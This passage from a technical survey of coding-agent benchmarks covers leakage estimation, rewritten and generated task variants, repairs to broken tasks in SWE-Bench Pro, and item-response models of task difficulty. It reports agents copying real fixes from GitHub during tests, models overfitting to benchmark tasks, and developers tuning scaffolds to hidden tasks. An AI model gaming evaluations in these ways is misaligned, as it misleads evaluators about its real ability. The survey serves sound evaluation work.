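One remedy is to keep some *anchor tasks* in both editions, so the evaluator can use them to compare an agent that took the old edition with one that took the new edition. But anchor tasks are old, so they may leak, and there are usually few of them. With 20 anchors and scores near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two agents is typically about 22 points.

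An evaluator can also use old agents as anchors by rerunning several of them on the new edition. Their average change gives a rough correction for the other agents' scores. The nine models with scores for both the January and February editions of SWE-rebench gained 15.7 points on average, so 60% in February corresponds to about 44% in January. This correction covers changes in both the tasks and the scaffold, but it requires the old models to remain available.

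The evaluator can also adjust for difficulty. In the invented example, the agent still solves 90% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones. Weighting these rates by the old mix of 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard tasks gives 58% again. This only works if the evaluator has a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the agent being tested.

To estimate leakage, the evaluator needs a control, a model that could not have seen the old tasks. Let *S* be the suspected model's score and *C* the control's. The leakage in the old score is then roughly

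$$(S_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{new}})-(C_{\text{old}}-C_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose the suspected agent falls from 70% to 44% while the control falls from 58% to 42%. The control's 16-point drop is due to difficulty, which leaves 10 of the suspected agent's 26 points as a sign of leakage. This calculation assumes that the harder tasks lower both agents' scores by the same number of points, which can easily be wrong. For example, if an agent could solve almost none of the old tasks, its score can barely fall on the harder ones.

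Badertdinov and colleagues published enough results to try this. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 31.1% on tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% on tasks from March and April. Four models released in 2024 serve as controls because they could not have seen either set, and their scores rose by 1.9 points on average. GPT-4.1 therefore scored about 6 points lower on the later tasks than it would have if its score had changed as theirs did. This is weak evidence of leakage, because each set had only a little over 100 tasks and the controls scored between 3% and 22%, well below GPT-4.1.

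A comparison between fresh tasks and SWE-bench Verified is even harder to interpret. All seven models the team compared did worse on the March and April tasks, and one version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%. The team suggests that leakage may have inflated some of the older scores. But SWE-bench had been public since late 2023, before any of these models were released, so none can serve as a control. Human experts had also screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench relies on automatic checks and may include more unsolvable tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found lower scores on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench, but that difference is hard to interpret too because the two benchmarks draw on different projects.

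Comparing two versions of one model avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version beat its December 2024 version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but scored 0.6 points lower on the fresh tasks. Harder tasks alone wouldn't normally change which version scores higher. This suggests that the update fitted the old benchmark better without improving the model's general ability, although about 100 fresh tasks are too few to establish this.

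### Private tasks written by experts

A private task can stay useful for longer than a public one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Toptal, a network of freelance engineers, with 100 new tasks in 87 open-source projects. Toptal published 24 of the tasks in November 2026 and keeps the other 76 private.

Engineers wrote the tasks as requests for changes to projects they knew well. The rules forbid basing a task on a bug that someone has already fixed in public, so a model can't have memorized the original fix. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines of code. Agents work without internet access and can't read the project's later history, the reference solution or the grader.

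The team also compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets. It matched project versions and task identifiers, measured how similar the requests and code were, and had a language model review the closest pairs. It found no duplicates, though a minority of the tasks involve the same part of a project as a public task. This check can't find similar tasks in a company's private training data. The projects are also public, so a model may know the surrounding code well.

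Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with margins of error of 4.7 and 5.5 points for the choice of tasks. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't success rates, and only 26.6% of Opus's runs and 23.4% of Astra's earned full marks. Toptal also chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so the scores don't describe performance on typical requests.

As the 24 public tasks spread, a model might do better on them than on the 76 private ones. This comparison would reveal only a large leak, because the gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about 11 points if scores vary from task to task as much as Opus 5.5's do. The groups may also have differed in difficulty from the start, so the evaluator should compare the gap with that of models tested before the public tasks were published.

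### What does the model's provider see?

Model providers can still see parts of a held-out task when their models are tested on it. Most leading models run only on their providers' servers, and Toptal's evaluation sends its requests there. A provider therefore receives the change request, the contents of every file the agent opens and the output of every command. It never receives the reference solution or the grader, but it receives its own model's attempts, some of which are correct.

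The provider's contract with the evaluator determines whether it may keep this material or train on it. A provider that kept the material could have its engineers write solutions to the tasks. Evaluators can avoid this risk by running the model on their own machines, but only if its developer has released it for download.

Scores also reveal information about hidden tasks, so a developer can tune an agent to them much as to public ones. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a scaffold that are equally good on the wider class of tasks. Each version raises the success rate on some tasks and lowers it on others, and these effects have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. On 76 held-out tasks, the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20/√76, or 2.3 points. The best version's true score on those tasks will be about 4.3 points above its success rate on the wider class.

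Running the winning version more times won't remove this gain, because that version is better suited to those 76 tasks. Evaluators can limit the gain by capping the number of submissions, withholding task-level results, and reserving some tasks for a single final test.

Private benchmarks can also be very small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, which is unlikely to be in any model's training data. It has only ten tasks, and each agent attempted each one eight times. The best agent succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. As an estimate of its success rate on similar tasks, that figure has a margin of error between 11 and 30 percentage points, depending on how the successes were spread across the ten tasks.

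### The rise and repair of SWE-Bench Pro

New tasks also need checking. For example, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro on 23 February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

The reason was a new audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In a separate review, with five engineers on each flagged task, 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

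The best agent had already passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have been undeserved, because some broken tasks had tests that accept incomplete work. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because real fixes leaked through the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

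Two teams published repaired versions in the autumn. The more extensive one, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. More than half of the repairs corrected only the grading files or the environment, so the 480 tasks repaired or discarded are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%.

One faulty task asks the agent to list the applications on a Mac. The instruction said to preserve their names exactly, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The team added the missing rule to the instruction. To check such a repair, the team had an engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix write a solution from the new instruction alone. They kept the repair only if that solution passed. When the tests themselves were faulty, the team usually discarded the task.

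The team also cut off the agents' internet access. In an earlier check, a leading model had copied the real fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved 237 of those tasks. The 114 it no longer solved make up almost 16% of the benchmark.

The other version, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, refined 102 tasks and also blocked sites that host code. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

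On V2, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 agents tested solves 87.2%. The repairs stop graders from rejecting correct work, but they don't make the tasks newer. All the public fixes are older than the tested models, and the team acknowledges that blocking the internet can't prevent memorization. The 99.4% score is therefore good evidence that the tasks are solvable, but it doesn't show how many an agent could solve without having seen the fixes in training.

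### Freshness against time for checking

An evaluator who releases tasks quickly has less time to find such faults, and automatic checks miss many of them. SWE-rebench checks that the original fix passes the tests, but this check also accepts tests that reject every other correct solution. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether tests were fair, and it agreed with human labels on 67% of the examples, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. The model scored 79% when judging whether the instructions were clear, compared with 80% for always giving the more common answer.

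Some faults show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. In the final audit for SWE-Bench Pro V2, 39 of the 200 flagged tasks were found only by studying failed runs. A new edition can't be checked this way until strong agents have attempted it.

Still, checking can finish before the tasks go stale. Engineers spent 404 hours on those 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. Reviewing the same share of a 57-task monthly edition would take about 30 hours, not counting the automatic audit and the agents' runs. Toptal does some of this work before release. Its graders must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to an unchanged project. For 35 of the tasks, they must also accept a different valid solution, and for 30 they must reject a deliberate cheat. The median project snapshot dates from 4 September 2026, and the tests of the seven models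 began on 1 October.

The right balance between fresh tasks and carefully checked ones depends on the purpose of the score. Leakage affects some models much more than others, so freshness matters most for ranking them. Faulty tests often lower every agent's score by a similar amount, as they did on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so careful checking matters most for estimating what share of the work an agent can do.

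*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leakage checks, any requirements that appear only in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset if one exists. The maintainers of a monthly benchmark could follow this advice by releasing a provisional score immediately and a corrected one after engineers examine the failed runs.

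## What do rewritten and generated versions of a task reveal?

Evaluators can also rewrite old tasks instead of collecting new ones. They can then compare an agent's results on each rewritten task with its results on the original, which comes from the same project and involves the same kind of work. If the agent does much worse on the rewritten version, it may have been relying on memory of the original.

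The login task from the first section, in which the agent must make a program refuse an empty password, can be changed in three ways:

- *Changed appearance*: The evaluator rewords the instruction and renames the files and functions. The original fix still works once the agent translates it into the new names.
- *Changed requirement*: An empty password must now open a guest account. The evaluator updates the tests to match, and the original fix fails them.
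- *Generated tasks*: A template has blanks for the faulty field, the values the program must refuse and the message it must show. Software fills them in afresh for every run and works out the correct result.

Each method exposes a different kind of memory.

| Method | Memory it can expose | Memory it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance | Wording, names and file locations | The idea behind the fix |
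| Changed requirement | The original fix and the rules in the original tests | Knowledge of the project that still helps |
| Generated tasks | Particular answers | A method that works only for this template |

### From school mathematics to code

Two 2024 studies based on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, made these methods well known. For GSM1k, people wrote about 1,200 new problems in the same style, and the researchers checked that human solvers found the two sets about equally hard. Some models scored clearly lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores barely fell. GSM-Symbolic turned 100 of the original problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Models generally scored lower when the numbers changed, and adding a single irrelevant clause cut scores by up to 65%.

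Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalysed the GSM-Symbolic results in 2025. They argued that chance could explain much of the spread in results between versions. They also argued that the templates tended to produce larger numbers than the original problems, so changing only the numbers tended to make the arithmetic harder.

Later benchmarks apply the same idea to software. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) introduces RepoReason, which tests reasoning about the code of whole projects. A language model renames variables, restructures the code and removes comments, and in the same step changes constants and input data so that a remembered answer no longer fits. Running the changed code then gives the new correct results. RepoReason discards a version if the code doesn't run, if the new checks fail, or if the code calls a different sequence of library functions from the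 original. These rules ensure the new answer is correct, but they only partly control for difficulty, because the same sequence of calls can be harder to follow with different data.

### What happens when only the names change?

Chen and colleagues rewrote SWE-bench Verified in four ways, which lowered success rates by 6 to 14 points. A language model reworded each instruction, and a second model checked that nothing essential was missing. Software renamed the project's own files and functions, reordered definitions within files where this was safe, and replaced some code near the fault with different code that behaves the same way.

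The renaming is consistent across a project. If "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", then `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing "Query" changes too. The agent sees only the new names. Software translates the agent's commands back to the original names before running them, so the original tests can grade the work.

The team kept a reordered or rewritten version of the code only if every test that had passed still passed and the tests for the fault still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks for each of the four kinds of change and confirmed that the task was still the same.

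Renaming caused the largest drop of any single change. With all four changes in place, the agents also took more steps, and about 82% to 84% of the extra steps were spent exploring the project. Much of what the agents lost was therefore the ability to navigate the project. That isn't necessarily evidence of leakage, since an experienced Django programmer would also be slower if `QuerySet` had another name. But general familiarity with the projects probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, cited by Vrdoljak and colleagues, found that leading models reproduce SWE-bench's fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

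Rewriting the newer tasks, which served as a control, did not change the agents' success rate but did make them take more steps. Under a tight step limit, those extra steps could cause failures and lower the success rate for a reason unrelated to remembered fixes.

### MaxxBench

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes what the agent has to do in tasks taken from DeepSWE, a benchmark by the company Datacurve. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects, according to the research group Epoch AI. The tasks were written from scratch, and their solutions were never submitted to the projects. DeepSWE's hand-written graders check what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it.

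Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests. One change, for instance, requires lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the changes sharply reduced many agents' scores, a pattern suggesting that gains on the original benchmark partly reflect overfitting to its specific tasks. Qin and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two models in the same scaffold, using four runs of each original task and two of each modified one:

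| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 82% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 81% |

DeepSWE's solutions were never in the projects' histories, so neither model can have learned them there. If memory explains the drops, the models must have learned from the published benchmark or from training on similar tasks. Qin and colleagues favour the second explanation, benchmaxxing. The drops alone don't show which is right, since a model that had memorised the original solutions would also do worse on the modified tasks.

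### How uncertain is the drop?

Both versions of a task involve the same project, so the drop is a paired estimate, like the difference between two agents. The evaluator calculates the agent's share of passes on each version of task *i* and subtracts:

$$d_i = \hat s_i^{\,\text{old}} - \hat s_i^{\,\text{new}}, \qquad \text{drop} = \bar d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d_i$$

The paired formula then gives the standard error, but it requires results for each task. The averages in the table are not enough, though they do allow a cautious bound. The standard error is largest if all runs of a given version end the same way and an agent's results on the old version don't predict its results on the new one. (A negative relationship would make it larger still, but would be strange for two versions of one task.) In that case, it is

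$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{old}}(1-s_{\text{old}})+s_{\text{new}}(1-s_{\text{new}})}{89}}$$

This gives 6.3 points for Kimi and 6.9 for DeepSeek. The 95% interval for the drop would then be 3 to 28 points for Kimi and about 0 to 27 for DeepSeek. In practice, a hard task usually stays hard after a small change. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions, the intervals would be 7 to 25 points for Kimi and 4 to 23 for DeepSeek.

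The drops are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain. The 2.5-point difference between the two models' drops is much too small to show that Kimi relied more on memory.

Running each modified task only twice also leaves a lot of run variance. Suppose an evaluator rewrote the hypothetical 100-task benchmark without changing the agent's chance of success on any task. With four runs of each old version and two of each new one, the measured drop in success rate would still have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points.

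A smaller problem is that Qin and colleagues pooled only the runs that the grader had scored, so tasks with more scored runs have more weight. If runs crash more often on one version, leaving them out can also change the drop. Averaging within each task first would fix the weighting, and publishing the share of runs graded for each version would reveal any imbalance.

### Are the modified tasks simply harder?

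A modified task may require more work, which could explain the whole drop. Suppose each change adds one requirement that an agent meets 81% of the time when it gets everything else right. Kimi's score would then fall from 83.8% to 67.9%, almost exactly the observed result, even without any memorization. DeepSeek's drop would require a rate of 82%. Such similar rates are expected if the changes made the tasks harder for every agent, but two equally overfitted models would also produce them.

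Stricter tests can also lower a score. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the tasks in SWE-bench Verified unchanged but made their tests stricter. It used a language model to write tests for relevant lines of code that the old tests never ran. It then generated plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, and wrote further tests to catch them. The new tests covered 251 of the 500 tasks and rejected about a fifth of the 11,041 solutions examined. The top five agents' success rates fell by an average of 14.6 points.

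That is about as large as the drops on MaxxBench. Replacing lenient tests with stricter ones could therefore cause a drop of this size without any memorization. This doesn't show that MaxxBench's tests are stricter than the originals, and DeepSWE's hand-written graders probably left fewer gaps to close.

Even a change that seems irrelevant to a task can make an agent fail it. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* takes 802 existing tasks and gives agents a growing set of tools, written skills and specialist helper agents. Fixed rules determine how the set grows, with no language model involved. As it grew, leading agents sometimes failed tasks they had previously solved, although the model was the same. In the worst case, the benchmark's measure of retained performance fell by 34.7%. Rewriting a task to add files or tools might lower scores in the same way.

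Rewriting a task can also hide that an agent had memorized it, if the new version is easier. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that having seen a task helps when its tests require details that its description omits. If the rewritten description includes those details, an agent that relied on memory for the original may score just as well without it.

### How can evaluators control for difficulty?

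Experienced engineers can rate the difficulty of both versions without knowing which is the original. This takes little work, but people may misjudge difficulty for an agent. For example, lowercase filenames look trivial to a programmer but may be hard for an agent.

Measured human performance is better evidence, as long as nobody attempts both versions, since practice on one would help with the other. It is also expensive, because an evaluator needs about 135 independent attempts at each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 65%. Finding faulty tests takes much less work. Dan and colleagues had an engineer write a solution from the repaired instruction alone. One such solution per task would reveal many of the cases where a rewriter's new tests reject correct work. The evaluator should also confirm that the original fix fails the new tests, because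 if it passes, the change hasn't made the old answer wrong.

A model trained before the original tasks appeared can also serve as a control. The evaluator compares its drop with the suspected model's drop, as with old and new editions of a benchmark. But the result depends heavily on whether the evaluator measures the drop in points or as a share of the original score. For example, a control might score 40% on DeepSWE and 33% on MaxxBench. It would have lost 7 points, while Kimi lost 15.8, so memory would appear to account for 8.8 points of Kimi's drop. But the control would also have kept 82.5% of its original score. If Kimi had done the same, it would have scored 69.1%, only 1.1 points above its actual result. A control with about the same original score as the suspected model avoids this problem, but it may be hard to find because older models are usually weaker.

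Chen and colleagues reversed this control by keeping the same model and applying the same changes to tasks that couldn't have been in its training data. This works well for automatic renaming, which follows the same procedure on any project, but is less convincing for changes designed separately for each task.

It also helps to write versions of the task that remove a requirement, as well as versions that add one. An agent that understands the task should do at least as well on the easier version. If it does worse and its failed solutions still follow the deleted rule, those failures are much stronger evidence of memorization than ordinary failures are. Schaeffer and Räuker used the same logic in their experiment, where Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying a hidden test rule that the edited task contradicted.

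An even stronger design requires planning before the benchmark comes out. The authors write two versions of every task, toss a coin to decide which one to publish and keep the other private. Either version may be harder, but the coin makes this equally likely to favour the published or the private set, so a consistent advantage on the published set points to leakage or tuning. Suppose there are 100 pairs, the agent makes five runs at each version, and its chance of success typically differs by 20 points between the two versions of a task. The average run variance is 0.154, as in the invented benchmark, so the standard error is

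$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2 + 0.154/5 + 0.154/5}{100}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

An advantage of about 9 points would be detectable 80% of the time, but the authors have to write twice as many tasks.

### Can a model learn the generator?

A template can produce millions of versions, but these are not independent tasks, because an agent that has learned the method one template requires will solve nearly every version of it. In the formula for tasks and repeated runs, each template therefore counts as a task and each generated version as a run. A benchmark of 5,000 problems drawn from 100 templates still has much of the uncertainty of a 100-task benchmark.

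If the generator is public, developers can also train on its output. Whether the resulting gain counts as skill depends on what the score is meant to describe. Suppose a simulator generates flight-refund requests for an airline and covers every combination of ticket, date and rule that its staff will meet. An agent that learns to handle all of them has learned the job. But if the correct booking is always first in the simulated customer's list, an agent may learn only to pick the first booking. It will then handle new requests from the simulator correctly but refund the wrong flight when a real customer's correct booking is not listed first.

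A developer, human or machine, who has only a few examples to work from can also tailor a solution to them. *AgentSWE* (2026) asks coding agents to build or improve other agents in 25 assignments. The builder receives a requirement, some starting material and a set of example cases, and the grader then tests the finished agent on cases the builder has not seen. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026), systems that scored above 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. Part of this gap comes from overfitting to the examples, and part comes from programs that failed to run. A generator that supplied new examples on demand would make it harder to fit particular cases, but the builder could still fit patterns in the generator's output.

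To detect this, the evaluator needs private templates as well as new values. The benchmark's developers split the templates at random into a public and a private group before publication. Suppose an agent later scores 88% on new versions of the public templates and 62% on the private ones, while an agent trained before publication scores 60% and 58%. The older agent's 2-point gap suggests that the two groups are about equally hard. The newer agent's gap is 26 points, and the extra 24 or so suggest that it has learned the public templates. This is overfitting if the private templates cover the same work as the public ones.

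## How is the difficulty of a task estimated?

When agents score lower on a new edition of a benchmark, evaluators need a measure of task difficulty to tell whether the score fell because old answers had leaked or because the new tasks are harder. Evaluators commonly estimate difficulty in four ways.

| Source | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate each task | A little expert time per task | What is hard for people may be easy for agents, and the reverse |
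| Skilled people do the task against the clock | Several paid attempts per task | Long tasks look hard, and people who fail drop out of the average |
| Count the agents that fail | Many agent runs per task | The result depends on which agents took part |
| Predict difficulty from the task's text | A few model requests per task | The text may not reveal what makes the task hard |

### Ratings, times and failure counts

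Expert ratings give a rough ordering of tasks by difficulty. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, has 555 tasks that its authors labelled easy, medium or hard. All 16 agents did at least as well on easier groups as on harder ones. But the best agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 88% of the easy tasks, 82% of the medium ones and 80% of the hard ones, and the gap between medium and hard is small enough to be chance.

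*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) accepts a task's difficulty for a human expert as a reasonable starting point, but warns that an agent can get completely stuck on an interactive text menu, which people find easy.

Human time has a natural unit, but it is expensive to measure. The best-known collection of such measurements comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe its method in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each of 228 tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable measurements, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would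 have needed much longer tend to give up.

The time a task takes a person also depends on the amount of work, which matters less to an agent that can automate it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on an ordinary computer, compared people's estimates of the time needed with agents' results. The tasks that were hard for agents included 76% of those estimated to take a person over two hours and 44% of those estimated to take under half an hour. The shorter tasks were often hard because they required the agent to read the screen closely and interact with it.

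A language model can cheaply estimate how long a task would take a human. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.65 between such estimates for 1,000 programming-contest problems and the average time of the five fastest human solvers. Estimates this accurate are good enough to compare large groups of tasks, but not to rank two similar tasks.

The share of agents that fail a task directly measures its difficulty for agents. Calculating this share costs little if the results already exist and a lot if they don't, since one agent's full run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. The share can also mislead, because it depends on the ability of the agents that attempt the task. If only weak agents attempt one task, only strong agents attempt another, and half fail in each case, the failure rates are equal even though the second task is harder. *Your Benchmark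 Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives this dependence on ability as its reason for using *item response theory*, a family of models from educational testing that estimates the ability of agents and the difficulty of tasks together.

### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest version is the one-parameter or *Rasch* model. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, and the success probability depends only on the gap between them:

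$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

This is the *logistic function*. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. An agent succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. The rate falls to 27% at one unit below and 12% at two units below. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by about 2.7.

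Suppose the agent in the invented 100-task benchmark has ability 0. Its success probability is 90% on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones, so their difficulties are −2.2, 0 and 2.2. An agent with ability 1 would succeed on 96% of the easy tasks, 73% of the medium ones and 23% of the hard ones, and its overall success rate would be 72% instead of 58%.

The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* *a* for each task, which sets how sharply success depends on ability:

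$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

An agent whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty has an 88% chance of success if *a* is 2 and a 62% chance if *a* is 0.5. If *a* is 0, every agent has a 50% chance, so an agent's result on the task gives no information about its ability.

When tasks differ in discrimination, their order of difficulty depends on the agent's ability. For example, one task might have *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, and another *b* = 0 and *a* = 0.5. An agent with ability −1 solves the first 5% of the time and the second 38% of the time. An agent with ability 2 solves them 95% and 73% of the time, so the first task is easier for this agent.

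The extra parameter makes little difference to how agents rank. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted both models to 166 agents' results on the 473 SWE-bench Verified tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The two-parameter model described the results better, but the two models' estimates of the agents' abilities had a correlation of 0.995.

*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses four parameters. The two extra ones are a floor, for tasks that a weak agent can pass by guessing, and a ceiling, for tasks that even a very strong agent sometimes fails. A ceiling well below 100% may indicate a faulty test.

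### Fitting the model

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 250 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a real software project in which the researchers planted security flaws. The agent must find and repair the flaws without being told what or where they are. Eleven agents attempted every task four times, which gives 11,000 results.

Nobody observes the abilities or difficulties, so software searches for the values that make the observed results most probable. It can start with every value at zero and compare the model's predictions with the results. If an agent passed more often than predicted, the software raises its ability. If agents passed a task less often than predicted, it raises the task's difficulty. It repeats this until the two agree. For agent *m*, with $c_{mj}$ passes in $n_{mj}$ attempts at task *j*, the best fit satisfies

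$$\sum_j c_{mj} = \sum_j n_{mj}\,p_{mj}$$

The left side is the agent's observed number of passes and the right side is the predicted number. The same equation holds for each task, with the sum taken over agents.

When every agent attempts every task equally often, these equations give higher abilities to agents with more passes and higher difficulties to tasks with more failures, so the Rasch model ranks both exactly as simple counts would. It corrects for the strength of the agents only when different agents attempted different tasks. For *CWE-bench*, the model adds a common scale for agents and tasks.

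That scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues follow a common convention and set the average ability to zero. Adding a strong agent to the data would therefore lower the other agents' ability estimates, even though those agents had not changed. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving every discrimination gives the same predictions.

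### Tasks that nobody solves

On 20 of the *CWE-bench* tasks, all eleven agents failed every attempt, which gives 44 failures per task. Raising the estimated difficulty of such a task always makes 44 failures more probable, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. A task that every agent always solves has a best-fitting difficulty of minus infinity.

One remedy is to drop these tasks before fitting. The other is to add a Bayesian prior for the difficulties, which gives a finite estimate that depends largely on the prior. Suppose all 44 failures came from agents with ability 0. With a normal prior centred on 0, the most probable difficulty is 2.7 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 4.5 if it is 3. Those difficulties imply that such an agent has a 6% or 1% chance of success, respectively. We can't tell from the data which estimate is right, and this matters most for very hard benchmarks,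 where many tasks have no successes.

### Sixty-six tasks above the best agent

The strongest *CWE-bench* agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had a success rate of 67%. The fitted model places the difficulty of 66 of the 250 tasks above this agent's ability, so the agent should solve each of them less than half the time. These 66 must include the 20 tasks that no agent solved, so at least one agent solved each of the other 46.

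To measure the uncertainty, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues refitted the model to 300 bootstrap samples. The 95% interval for the number of tasks with estimated difficulty above the best agent's estimated ability was 48 to 78. The interval accounts for chance variation in the results but not for the possibility that a single scale is the wrong model.

The agents fall into three tiers. For a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42%. Each tier is about 0.8 units above the next. The four agents in the top tier have overlapping intervals.

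The estimated difficulty of a single task is less certain than the overall pattern. If every agent has about an even chance at a task, 44 independent attempts give its difficulty a standard error of 0.3 units. If each agent's four attempts always ended the same way, they would amount to only 11 independent observations, and the standard error would be 0.6. An error of that size is substantial, because an agent with a 50% chance at one task would have a 65% chance at another 0.6 units easier.

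Researchers disagree about how many agents are needed to estimate task difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* found its estimates stable with 12 models. Bulut cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that even 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of test questions well. In Bulut's simulations, estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. Because the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 units, that correlation still allows a typical error of about 0.4 units per task. The number of agents needed depends on the purpose, since a dozen can separate easy tasks from hard ones but can't reliably rank tasks of similar difficulty.

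### Predicting difficulty without running an agent

A fitted model describes existing results, but benchmark designers would also like to know how hard a draft task is before paying for any runs. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to estimate this for four coding benchmarks. They fitted a Rasch model to public results, then trained a linear formula to predict each task's difficulty from its instruction, the project's code, the tests and the reference solution. A language model turned this material into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), and another rated each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs.

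They measured accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The baseline treated all tasks as equally hard and based its predictions only on each agent's average success rate, or on the model's average for a new benchmark.

| What the formula had not seen | Baseline | Prediction | Fit to the actual results |
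|---|---|---|---|
| Some SWE-bench Verified tasks | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Some GSO tasks | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-Bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

In GSO, agents have to make programs faster. The last column shows how well a Rasch model describes the data when it has already used the results it is tested on, so it is roughly the limit for any forecast of difficulty rather than a prediction. The predictions closed 30% to 54% of the gap between the baseline and that limit. For a new benchmark, the ratings alone scored 0.696 and 0.743, slightly better than the combination shown.

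Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, object that AUC can look good even when the difficulty estimates are useless. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so knowing which agent made an attempt helps predict the outcome. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806. This objection applies to an AUC quoted alone, but Ge and colleagues' baseline includes the differences between agents, so their improvements over it reflect information about tasks.

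Krsteski and Meyer used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which cover web browsing, mathematics and office work as well as coding. They scored predictions by the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within each benchmark, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Their baseline, which used only the length of the task's text, had a correlation of 0.09. Using their full set of features raised it to 0.40 for new tasks from benchmarks used to fit the formula, but only to 0.23 for tasks from other benchmarks.

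One useful feature was *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, then recorded the entropy of small open models as they read that text. Entropy features from one of these models had a rank correlation of 0.19 on their own.

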